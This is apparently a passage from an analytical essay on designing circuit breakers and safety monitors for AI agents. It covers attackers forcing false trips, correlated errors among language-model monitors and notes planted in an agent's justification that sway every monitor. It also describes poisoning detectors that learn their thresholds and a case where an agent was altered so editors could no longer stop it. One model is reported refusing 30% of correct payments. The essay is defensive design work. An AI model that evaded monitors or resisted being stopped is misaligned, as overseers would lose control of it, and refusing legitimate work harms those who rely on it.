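An attacker who forces trips at a rate *f* per agent-hour adds *f*·*D* to the cost, but only at settings where the attacker gains more from a trip than it costs to force one. The table uses *f* = 0.01, or about one forced trip a day across the four agents.

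| Setting | False-positive rate | Miss rate | No attack | Attack works at A and B | Attack works everywhere | Attack works at A and B, trip costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (most sensitive) | 1% | 5% | $5.50 | $10.50 | $10.50 | $1.50 |
| B (medium) | 0.1% | 20% | $2.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $2.55 |
| C (least sensitive) | 0.01% | 50% | $5.05 | $5.05 | $10.05 | $5.01 |

With no attack, B is cheapest. If the attacker can profitably force trips at A and B but not at C, C becomes the cheapest, even though it misses half of all dangers, and A costs more than having no breaker. But C is cheaper than B only if the attacker forces more than about 0.005 trips per agent-hour, or one every two days in the shop.

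If the attack works at every setting, it adds the same $5 to each, so B still has the lowest cost. Moving from B to C in response would raise the cost from $7.50 to $10.05 without stopping the attack.

The last column shows how much the best setting depends on the cost of a trip. At $50 per trip, the most sensitive setting is best, as it would be with no attack. The choice between A and B depends only on whether a trip costs more or less than about $167, because the attack adds the same amount to both. Making trips cheaper may also reduce what the attacker gains, which could end the attack.

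There is some evidence that *D* can vary this much between designs. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against prompt injection on harmless tasks. Most of the defences that inspect an agent's behaviour had false-positive rates of about 10%, and agents completed fewer tasks as a result. One defence, Task Shield, had a very high false-positive rate but little effect on the agents' performance, because it steers a suspicious agent back to its task instead of blocking it.

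A false-positive rate of 10% is ten times the highest in the table. If it applied to each agent-hour and every false positive caused a $500 trip, false trips alone would cost $50 an hour, five times as much as having no breaker. Ji and colleagues measured the rate on users' requests, so it doesn't convert directly into an hourly rate. But even a low rate per action can become a high rate per hour. Claude Code's full classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent taking thirty harmless actions an hour would have about an 11% chance of at least one wrong flag each hour, if the errors were independent. This is a good reason for a breaker to wait for several blocks before it trips.

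### What it costs to force a trip

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the cost to trip, meaning what the attacker must spend or control to force one trip. For a breaker that counts bad events, this is roughly

cost to trip = (threshold − normal level) × cost of each bad event

The shop's order breaker opens at fifty failed orders, and twenty are normal, so an attacker has to add thirty junk orders to trip it. If each costs the attacker ten cents, a trip costs $3. Doubling the threshold to a hundred raises that to $8, which would hardly deter a rival who expects to gain $200 from the outage, and it would make the breaker slower to detect real faults.

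Making each bad event cost the attacker more works better here. If every order required a $7 deposit, which the customer lost if the order was junk, thirty junk orders would cost more than $210, and the threshold could stay at fifty. The rival would then lose money on each trip, unless it paid with stolen cards. Some honest customers might dislike the deposit, though. For the same reason, signals that require a registered account or a hijacked agent are better to count than signals that anyone can produce with a web form.

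The formula doesn't work for an attacker who fakes the signal, because reusing text that fools a guardrail takes almost no effort. If the text pushes the guardrail's danger score for an action to its maximum, no threshold on that score will prevent a trip. The string that stopped Claude was free and worked every time, so an attacker could use it with almost no effort at any setting.

*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (2022) models a quantity similar to the cost to trip. An attacker distorts the messages a detector receives and incurs a "lying cost" that depends on how far they depart from the originals. The attacker weighs this against the damage to the detector's performance. The model suits an attacker who needs to stay inconspicuous, but someone trying to trip a breaker wants the message to look abnormal and is limited instead by money, access and the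 risk of being caught afterwards.

### Most alarms are false

When real dangers are rare, even an accurate breaker trips mostly by mistake. In a million agent-hours at the medium setting, the breaker would catch eight of ten real dangers. It would also trip in 0.1% of the remaining hours, or about a thousand times, so less than 1% of its trips would be real. The shop would see about 35 false trips a year and a real one every three or four years.

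Axelsson made this calculation for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office that produced a million log records a day and suffered two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million were suspicious. Even if the detector caught all 20, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would mean that only 66% of alarms were real. At a rate of one in 1,000, the figure fell to about 2%. Improving the detection rate barely helped, because there were so many harmless records that the share of real alarms depended almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

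Test results can hide this problem. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes an automated system that investigates suspicious computers and recommends quarantining them. On labelled test data, 91% of its positive verdicts were correct. That percentage would be lower on a network where attacks were rarer than in the test data.

A breaker can be well set even if few of its alarms are real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Which is worse depends on the ratio of *D* to *L*. In the example, a trip costs $500 and a missed danger costs 2,000 times as much, so the breaker pays for itself if more than about one trip in 2,000 is real. At the medium setting, about one trip in 126 is real.

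Forced trips lower the share of trips that are real. With 10,000 forced trips per million agent-hours, only about one trip in 1,400 is real at the medium setting, which is still enough to justify the breaker. At the most sensitive setting, the share falls to about one in 2,100, which makes that setting worse than having no breaker. An operator who has seen hundreds of false trips in a row may not be convinced by this arithmetic and could make the breaker less sensitive anyway.

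### Detection thresholds as a game

Security researchers have long studied how to set alarm thresholds against intelligent attackers, but mostly attackers who want to avoid detection. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a two-move game. The defender chooses a threshold, then the attacker, who knows it, chooses when to start an attack that continues until it is detected. The defender's total loss is what it spends investigating false alarms plus the damage done before detection. The best threshold is the one that gives the lowest total loss when the attacker picks the most damaging start time.

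The false alarms in this game happen by chance, so the attacker can't cause them. The paper's main recommendation is to vary the threshold over time. Damage to a water network is worse when demand is high, so the detector should be more sensitive then and less sensitive at quiet times. In simulations, this beat a fixed threshold. But if a rival can trip a shop's breaker, the same policy would make it easiest to trip on the busiest day of the year, when an outage does the most harm.

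The idea that the attacker chooses the moment does apply here. If a trip costs $500 on an average day and $5,000 on the busiest one, a rival will force trips on the busiest day. The designer should therefore use $5,000 for forced trips in the cost formula and $500 for accidental ones.

Other games in this literature also leave out forced alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) reviews several, including one that ignores the harm from false alarms. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) points out that a low threshold forces an attacker who wants to stay hidden to use weaker attacks, a benefit the simple formula leaves out. A low threshold may therefore reduce *L* as well as the miss rate, which is an argument against raising it too readily.

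Some researchers recommend choosing the threshold at random. According to *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018), earlier work found that this could force attackers to design less efficient attacks, since they can't tell how much they can get away with. But as with a secret threshold, someone who wants to trip the breaker can overshoot. If the shop's limit varied between forty and sixty failed orders, an attacker could trip it every time by adding forty junk orders to the usual twenty, only ten more than the fixed limit of fifty required.

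### Should several monitors vote?

A breaker can combine votes from several monitors. The table compares three voting rules with a single monitor, assuming that each monitor has the medium setting's error rates (a 0.1% false-positive rate and a 20% miss rate) and that the monitors err independently. It also shows what happens if an attacker takes control of one monitor and makes it always or never vote to trip.

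| Votes needed to trip | False trips | Misses | Captured monitor always votes to trip | Captured monitor never votes to trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single monitor | 0.1% | 20% | Attacker trips it at will | Breaker never trips |
| 1 of 2 | 0.2% | 4% | Attacker trips it at will | 20% misses |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0001% | 36% | 0.1% false trips | Breaker never trips |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0003% | 10.4% | 0.2% false trips | 36% misses |

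If one vote can trip the breaker, it catches more dangers, but each extra monitor gives an attacker another way to halt the system. Requiring two monitors to agree almost eliminates false trips, but lets an attacker who captures one of them disable the breaker. Requiring two votes out of three is the only rule in the table that prevents an attacker with one captured monitor from doing either. In the earlier example, this rule would cost about $1.04 per agent-hour with no attack, compared with $2.50 for one monitor, not counting the cost of the extra monitors.

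In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) gives a general rule that covers this case, applying results from distributed computing to monitors that check an agent's actions. If an attacker can make some number of monitors wrongly approve or wrongly block actions, the system needs more than twice that number in total, so it needs at least three monitors to withstand one corrupted monitor and five to withstand two. With exactly the minimum, majority voting is the only rule that stops the attacker from either getting harmful actions approved or blocking harmless ones.

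Adding monitors may also increase false alarms without catching much more. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested classifiers that raise an alarm when the inputs to a deployed safety system change. The best classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third did not increase the total. When any one classifier can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates. It is near the sum if the classifiers' false alarms rarely coincide.

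### Similar models aren't independent voters

The figures in the voting table are based on monitors making mistakes independently, but language models' mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them, so choosing the best model from each company doesn't guarantee independent votes.

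Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of votes. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

where *r* is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of a hundred people as the right answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

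*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels, reports a similar figure of about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Changing the model therefore helps more than changing its instructions, but the benefit is limited.

Such a panel doesn't always beat its best member. It did in *SynthAVE*, but not by any meaningful margin in Kohli's tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

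A correlation of 0.39 would undo most of the benefit of requiring two votes. If two monitors each have a false-positive rate of *a*, the chance that both are wrong together is

*a*² + *r*·*a*·(1 − *a*)

If two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of *a* = 0.1% and their errors are independent, the rate at which both raise a false alarm is 0.0001%, a thousand times lower than for one monitor. With a correlation of *r* = 0.39, it is 0.039%, less than three times lower. The correlation for rare false alarms may differ from the one Kohli measured on sentences, but even a small correlation greatly increases the joint rate.

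The best direct evidence on agents concerns missed dangers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested language-model judges and a set of 174 fixed text patterns on 560 actions that a safety system should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors had been independent. The text patterns alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

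So a weaker monitor that works differently can be more useful than a second good one of the same kind, but it still has to be competent. On a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for, the rules missed 53%. Yang also cautions that the data don't prove that the rules and judges are independent, and that nobody in the test was trying to fool them.

A deliberate attack could cause much more overlap in monitors' errors than ordinary mistakes do. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that an attacker who exploits a property shared by several classifiers can defeat all of them with the effort needed to defeat one. If a breaker needs votes from two of three monitors and they share such a property, tripping it would take no more effort than fooling a single monitor. Even without capturing any monitors, an attacker can plant one piece of text that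 could influence every monitor that reads it.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini tested this on payments, the shop's most dangerous activity. He paired each of four small open models with each of three sources of evidence, making twelve monitors. The sources were an invoice email, the company's record of the supplier and the supplier's website. Each monitor compared its source with the payment an agent had proposed, and could also read the agent's note justifying the payment. The attacker tried to get fraudulent payments approved and correct ones blocked.

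A forged invoice could fool the monitors that read invoices, but it had no effect on the others. A false warning in the agent's note, however, could persuade monitors on all three sources to block a correct payment. Zanolini therefore tried a rule that approves a payment if the monitors in favour have together read at least two sources, no matter how many others object. On new data, including attacked payments, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

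The rule failed a stricter test that Zanolini had set in advance. After one planted note, the only monitors still approving the payment came from a single source, and no voting rule can then guarantee that it will tell a correct payment from a forgery. Adding a simple program that compares the payment with the supplier record solved this for the attacks he measured, because persuasive text doesn't affect the program's result. When he hid the agent's note from the monitors, the blocking attacks lost nearly all their effect.

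Stronger models did much better in further tests that weren't planned in advance. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the planted notes in all but one case. But Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence looked tampered with, while Astra and Argon refused none. An attacker might exploit that caution by making genuine documents look suspicious, although this would affect only the monitors that read those documents.

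The payments were synthetic, and a monitor could look up the correct answer for each one, which may not be possible for a vague complaint about an agent's behaviour. The result also depends on counting approvals, because a breaker that halts when monitors covering two sources object would still be vulnerable to a note that reaches all the monitors. A safer design would let the payment agent continue as long as monitors covering two sources confirm its payments, and would treat objections as a reason to look more closely.

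### When the averages mislead

The best setting depends on *p* and *L*, which nobody knows precisely. If there is no attack and each trip costs $500, the medium setting is cheapest when *p*·*L* is between $1.50 and $30 per agent-hour, and the example used $10. If dangers were ten times as common as in the example, the most sensitive setting would be best, and if they were a tenth as common, the least sensitive would be.

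The shop can't learn *p* quickly from experience. If it runs its four agents for a year without any danger, it can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 0.000086. That limit is nearly nine times the value in the example, and if *p* were that high, the most sensitive setting would be the best choice. A large company with thousands of similar agents would learn faster, but its estimate could become outdated whenever it changed the model or the agents' tasks.

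Attackers also respond to the setting. The example treats *p* as fixed, but a thief who learns that the shop's breaker now misses half of all dangers has more reason to try. The thief could also be the person forcing the trips. With forced trips possible at the more sensitive settings, the least sensitive one had the lowest cost, at $5.05 compared with $7.50. If moving to it made real dangers 50% more common, its cost would rise to $7.55 and the advantage would disappear.

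Averages are least reliable for catastrophic losses. Suppose 999 dangers in 1,000 cause no damage and the other costs $1 billion. The average loss is $1 million, so the formula gives the same setting as it would if every danger cost $1 million. A shop might survive a $1 million loss but not a $1 billion one, and the larger loss may also harm people who had no say in the threshold.

A designer could first set a maximum miss rate, then compare costs only among the settings that meet it. If the shop refused to miss more than 10% of dangers, only the most sensitive setting in the example would qualify. The shop then couldn't raise the threshold to prevent forced trips, so it would have to reduce the cost of each trip or make trips harder to force.

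## Do false alarms lead operators to loosen or remove breakers?

Operators sometimes loosen or remove a breaker that trips too often. China's securities regulator suspended a stock-market breaker after four trading days, though nobody showed that an attacker had tripped it. A breaker can also become useless without any change to its settings if the people who should investigate each trip stop doing so. And if a breaker learns what is normal from recent data, an attacker may be able to shift its threshold without the operator making any decision.

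### Guards who stop coming

The best-known version of this attack comes from burglary. *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a thief who sets off a gallery's alarm on a stormy night and hides in the bushes. The guards come out and find nothing. Half an hour later he sets it off again, the guards stay indoors, and he breaks in. Psychologists call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect.

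The scenario is invented, but Anderson writes that deliberate false alarms work especially well against sites without round-the-clock guards. The storm also helps the attacker, because bad weather sets off most alarm systems and the guards can blame it for the alarms. Someone attacking the shop could similarly trip the breakers just after a software update, when the staff expect a few errors.

Anderson cites experience from electronic warfare that radar operators perform worse when the false-alarm rate exceeds about 15%. He says most people who respond to burglar alarms face a higher rate, but he doesn't say how the rate is calculated. If it means the share of alarms that are false, the shop's breaker far exceeds 15%, since over 99% of its trips at the medium setting are false even when nobody is attacking.

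After three to five false alarms from one site in a year, many police forces won't send a car again until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the site. This saves many wasted journeys, but a burglar who knows the rule knows how many false alarms to cause. The shop, with about 35 accidental trips a year, would reach five in less than two months even without an attack.

### More trips than anyone can check

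Reviewers who take every alarm seriously can still run out of time. Anderson reports that thieves in New Jersey cut three main telephone cables, which knocked out phones and alarms at three police stations and thousands of homes and businesses. They then stole watches worth $2.1 million wholesale. The police may have trusted the alarms, but they couldn't respond everywhere.

Suppose the shop grows into a company with 1,000 agents and keeps the medium setting, B. It now has about one false trip an hour. An attacker forces ten more. Reviewers can check only four agents an hour, so the company puts the rest back to work unchecked to keep the business running.

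The table shows how many real dangers get through, either because the breaker misses them or because the company releases the agent without reviewing the trip. It assumes that reviewers pick which trips to check at random and always judge them correctly.

| Setting | Forced trips per hour | All trips per hour | Share checked | Real dangers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
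| B | 10 | 11 | 36% | 71% |
| C, attack still works | 10 | 10.1 | 40% | 80% |
| C, attack no longer works | 0 | 0.1 | 100% | 50% |

The attack raises the share from 20% to 71% without anyone changing the breaker. Switching to the least sensitive setting, C, removes nearly all the accidental trips, but these were only one in eleven. If the attacker can still force trips at C, the reviewers are almost as busy as before, and the breaker now misses half of all dangers.

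If C does stop the attack, the share falls to 50%. The manager's decision to loosen the breaker would then have been reasonable, and a thief who tripped it repeatedly to get it loosened would still be much better off than before the attack.

The company could instead keep each halted agent stopped until somebody checks it. No danger would get through unchecked, but the queue would grow by seven agents an hour. After a day, 168 agents would be waiting, about a sixth of the total, and managers would be under heavy pressure to release them or switch the breaker off.

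### China's four-day breaker

China's regulator introduced its stock market circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for share prices. The breaker was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for fifteen minutes. A move of 7% closed the market for the day.

The breaker tripped on 4 January, its first day in use. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index reached the 7% limit seven minutes after the halt. On 7 January the index fell past both the 5% and 7% limits again. The session lasted half an hour, most of it after the index had fallen 5%. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker from the following day.

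Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the regulator saying that the breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a review from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, attributes part of the fall to the end of a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders. Neither account attributes the fall to an attacker. The suspension is evidence that an operator under pressure may abandon a breaker within days, but it doesn't show how easily someone could cause this deliberately.

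The breaker was probably too sensitive from the start. BOFIT reports that the same rule would have halted trading 20 times in the summer of 2015, and analysts told Reuters that the breaker's two limits were too low and too close together. Removing it may have been right, but the regulator announced the suspension on the day of the second closure, which left little time to work out a better threshold.

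The United States handled a similar problem differently, loosening its market-wide breaker but keeping it. The breaker first tripped in October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5%, halted trading for thirty minutes. Prices fell quickly after the market reopened, and a second limit closed it early. Because the limits were set in points, they had become smaller percentages as the index rose, making the breaker more sensitive without anyone adjusting it. Regulators identified this fault and corrected it by changing to percentage limits, with a much wider band.

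Vereckey writes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school, that the American breaker didn't trip again until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it tripped four times in ten days. Hui Chen, the finance professor she interviews, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working properly as prices approached the limit. He recommends looking for more direct evidence of disorderly trading than price alone. For the shop, this would mean checking whether failed orders are a good sign of danger before deciding how many to allow.

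### Can a breaker help to trip itself?

Some observers thought China's breaker had made the selling worse, because traders who expected a halt hurried to sell before it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues explain it with a mathematical model in the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about what shares are worth. In the 2017 draft's account, nobody can sell during a halt, whatever the news, which is especially risky for investors who have borrowed to buy shares. The more optimistic investors therefore sell shares to reduce their borrowing as the price nears the limit. The price must fall far enough for the pessimists to buy those shares. That fall brings the price closer to the limit, so prices become more volatile and a halt more likely.

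The researchers compared these predictions with trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the main American share index. Vereckey reports that volatility and trading increased as the market approached the breaker's limit, and that volatility rose faster near the limit. This fits the model, though a market that has just fallen a long way might be volatile even without a breaker.

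China had no market-wide breaker in 2015, so price data from that year can't show whether traders rush to avoid a halt. This limits an analysis of that year's minute-by-minute CSI 300 prices, which found no sign that a 5% move made a further move to 7% more likely. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn designers that if they choose a threshold using data from before the breaker existed, the breaker may trip much more often than the data suggest.

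*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent results in research on other markets. Market-wide trips are so rare that most studies use single stocks or futures, and the rules differ between exchanges.

AI agents could produce a similar rush if they can see a halt coming. Suppose the shop normally makes twenty payments a minute and its breaker stops all payments at forty. If an attacker pushes the count to thirty-five, every agent with an urgent invoice has a reason to pay it immediately, and five such payments trip the breaker. The attacker therefore has to cause only fifteen extra payments instead of twenty. Whether real agents would do this depends on their instructions and on what they can see. Hiding the count and the threshold from them would help prevent a rush.

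### Traders who push prices to a limit

Large investors in China do seem to have profited from a known threshold, though it was the daily price limit on individual stocks, not the 2016 circuit breaker. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) examines trading on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2015. An ordinary stock there couldn't rise or fall more than 10% in a day. Trading continued after a stock hit the limit, but only at prices within that range.

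Investors with average holdings above 10 million yuan tended to buy a stock on the day it reached the upper limit and sell it the next day. The price usually rose again the next morning, probably because other buyers assumed that the limit had held it down. In the longer run the price fell back, and it fell further when the large investors had bought more. Prices didn't keep rising like this after gains just below 10%.

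Some stocks of troubled companies had a tighter limit of 5%. Investors could often predict two or three months ahead that a company would move to this group, which let the researchers compare the same stocks before and after the change. Large investors began buying on the day of a big rise and selling the next day only after the tighter limit applied. Days with gains above 4% also became much more common. The tighter limit therefore seems to have encouraged the price swings it was supposed to calm.

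The study doesn't identify individual manipulators, and an investor can join a rising market without any plan to push it to the limit. It also concerns rises in single stocks, so it isn't evidence about who was selling in January 2016. The lesson for breaker design is that someone who gains nothing from a stoppage may still profit from how other people react to the threshold.

### Detectors that learn to accept an attack

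Some detectors learn what is normal from recent data and flag whatever differs from it, rather than using a fixed threshold that an attacker could pressure a manager into raising. Anyone who can influence that data may be able to change what these detectors flag.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested this in *ANTIDOTE* on a detector that looks for sudden floods of traffic in an internet backbone network. Each week the detector retrains on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of measurements. The detector treats variation along those patterns as normal and raises an alarm if too much of the traffic doesn't fit them.

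An attacker who plans to flood a target first sends smaller, uneven amounts of junk traffic along the same route. The detector includes these swings in the pattern it learns, so the later flood looks more normal. To do this, the attacker must control equipment or customers' machines where the route enters the network.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports results for Abilene, an American research network. With clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. After a week in which the attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic along the route, it missed twice as many, and with 10% extra it missed 24%. The most effective method added more junk traffic when the route was already busy.

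A slower version, which the researchers call Boiling Frog, needed less junk at any one time. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, the later attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Removing flagged traffic before each update gave limited protection because the gradual increase was less likely to raise an alarm.

Boiling Frog depends on not tripping the detector, unlike a forced trip. But if reviewers mark each forced trip as a false alarm and the system adds those cases to its examples of normal behaviour, the attacker can trip the breaker openly and the reviewers will accidentally train it to ignore the next attempt.

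The shop's order breaker could drift much faster than the network detector did. Suppose it opens at two and a half times the previous week's average number of failed orders per ten minutes, instead of always at 50. If 20 orders normally fail every ten minutes, the threshold starts at 50. An attacker adds 25 junk orders every ten minutes for a week, which keeps the total at 45 and raises the threshold to about 112. The next week the attacker keeps the total at 110, and the threshold rises to 275, more than five times its starting value, without the breaker having tripped.

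Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more resistant detector. It uses a new cut-off for raising alarms and measures how spread out the traffic is using a method based on the median, the middle value, which a few extreme readings hardly affect. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and with clean data it performed about as well as the original. But a median wouldn't protect the shop in the example above, because the attacker raises nearly every reading, which raises the median too.

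Other detectors may be harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and found them more robust to poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines a simpler detector, which compares new data with the average of past data. Its mathematical bounds show that an unconstrained attacker can poison this detector effectively, but that suitable constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. The conditions it analyses include limits on how much of the traffic the attacker controls and on the false-positive rate.

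### Correcting a breaker or weakening it

Some breakers really are too sensitive, and their operators should loosen them. Before loosening a breaker, an operator can remove the forced trips from the record and check whether they would still make the change.

In the company with 1,000 agents, someone who counts all eleven trips an hour would estimate a false-positive rate of 1.1%, which is higher than the accidental rate at the most sensitive setting, A. Excluding the ten forced trips gives 0.1%, the rate the company accepted when it chose the medium setting. The breaker's accuracy on ordinary work hasn't changed, so the trips alone are no reason to move to C.

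Anthropic's work on false positives in Claude Code passes this test, because the errors arose from its employees' ordinary work and nobody had deliberately caused them. The second stage of analysis removed most of them, but it can only clear actions that the first stage flagged. If it clears a dangerous action by mistake, the system allows something it would otherwise have blocked.

Anthropic's later change to the string that stopped Claude is easier to defend. The string's presence didn't indicate whether a request was dangerous, so making it harmless removed an easy attack without making the classifiers worse at recognising real dangers.

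The Wikipedia agent TomWikiAssist is a harder case. Its operator changed the code to resist the string, which from the operator's point of view fixed a weakness that a hostile stranger had exploited, but from the editors' point of view disabled a working way to stop the agent. Whether the change was a correction depends on who had the right to stop the agent, and that can't be determined from the record of trips.

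Users may also bypass a breaker that its operator hasn't changed. The security company Check Point warns that people may bypass safety mechanisms that interrupt work too readily, according to ETN, a Finnish electronics news site. Check Point sells security products, and the article gives no figures for how often this happens. If users do bypass a breaker, the operator's records might show that it rarely trips and seems well tuned, even though much of the work no longer passes through it.

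### Rules for changing a threshold

The company could start by leaving forced trips out of the data it uses to set thresholds or retrain detectors. Reviewers, who are already short of time, would have to investigate trips and decide which were deliberate, and they will sometimes be wrong. If they label half of the ten forced trips as accidents, the estimated false-positive rate is 0.6%, six times the true figure. They may also label real errors as attacks, in which case the company won't correct those errors.

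Forced trips are still useful for finding weaknesses. If one piece of text keeps fooling a guardrail, the company can exclude it from the threshold calculation and use it to test a repair. This rule does not protect against Boiling Frog, because reviewers never see traffic that doesn't trip the breaker.

A second rule would let operators lower sensitivity only after someone has found the cause of the trips, so the outages would continue during the investigation. Using the earlier cost figures, and assuming someone checks every trip, moving 1,000 agents from B to C would save about $2,450 an hour if it stopped the attack. If the attack continued, the move would add about $2,550 an hour in losses. The company should therefore wait unless it thinks the change has a better than even chance of working. If it waits three days and C would have stopped the attack, it misses about $176,000 in savings.

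Finding out is expensive, so a company might let operators weaken the breaker for a day in an emergency. When the day ended, somebody would have to decide again with more information, so the weaker setting wouldn't be forgotten. A thief who had planned for the change could still steal during that day.

The company should also keep to its maximum miss rate during an incident. With a maximum of 20%, it can't move to C, so it pays the extra $2,450 an hour throughout any attack that C would have stopped. The manager losing money from the outage shouldn't be able to raise the maximum alone, so someone else with the authority to raise it has to be available at night and at weekends.

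A detector that learns its threshold also needs limits on how fast and how far that threshold can rise. Suppose the shop lets its order threshold rise by at most 10% a week, and never above 80 without a review. The attacker who raised it to 275 in two weeks would now need five weeks to reach 80 and couldn't raise it further. But if the shop's business doubled and ordinary failures rose to 40, the breaker would trip too often until somebody approved a higher limit.

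A floor is only useful if the company knows how much the breaker is missing. Real dangers are too rare to show this quickly, since with 1,000 agents one arises about every hundred hours. The company could instead run harmless test cases that the breaker should catch. In thirty tests, it would expect about six misses at setting B and fifteen at C, so it would probably notice a large loss of sensitivity. If reviewers didn't know which trips were tests, the company could also check whether they still investigate properly. But one test an hour would take up to a quarter of the reviewers' time, and they have the least time to spare during an attack.

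## How can a breaker be built so that tripping it gains little?

A designer can make a forced trip less rewarding by having each trip stop less work for less time, and by ensuring the same trick fails after the reset. These changes don't require a less sensitive threshold, and less disruptive trips may even justify a more sensitive one. The main drawback is that a small, short stop may not contain a real danger, so operators still need a quick way to stop more of the system.

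### Stopping the smallest thing first

Suppose a supplier sends the shop an invoice that looks fraudulent. The breaker could hold that one payment, hold all of that supplier's payments, stop the payment agent from paying anyone, quarantine the agent, or halt all four agents. If the supplier sent the invoice to force a trip, they gain nothing when the breaker holds only that payment, because it delays only their own money. Stopping all payments delays every other supplier's money too. If the shop normally makes twenty payments a minute, that would delay about 1,200 payments an hour.

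A breaker should escalate in steps, first blocking the action, then removing the tool, then quarantining the agent, and only then halting the whole group of agents. The risk is that a hijacked agent will look for another route after a block. For example, it might send a blocked payment as a refund. The breaker can reduce this risk by treating all tools that move money as one group and by counting blocked attempts, as Claude Code and Codex do.

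Software companies already sell breakers that let an operator choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An attacker would gain most from the account-wide halt, so a company using the product would want to give fewer people permission to order that than to halt a single request.

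A stop can be limited to one group only if the system can tell that group from the rest. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein, describes a US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

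The shop could have the same problem if its four agents shared one login to the payment system, because revoking that login would cut off all four. Separate credentials for each agent and each tool take more work to manage, but the shop has to set them up before it needs to stop a single agent or tool.

### Tightening the response as evidence grows

A breaker can also start with a mild response and make it stricter. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends throttles based on token use, software calls or spending, as well as temporary isolation. A designer could throttle an agent when something looks odd, restrict its tools if more evidence appears, and freeze it only if the evidence is strong.

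A throttle should limit each source of requests rather than the total. Suppose fake invoices raise the number of attempted payments from 20 to 60 a minute. If the breaker lets the payment agent make only 20 of them a minute, chosen at random, about 7 will be genuine and 13 fake, so two-thirds of the genuine payments will be delayed. A limit of two payments a minute for each supplier would leave most honest suppliers unaffected, unless the attacker controlled many supplier accounts.

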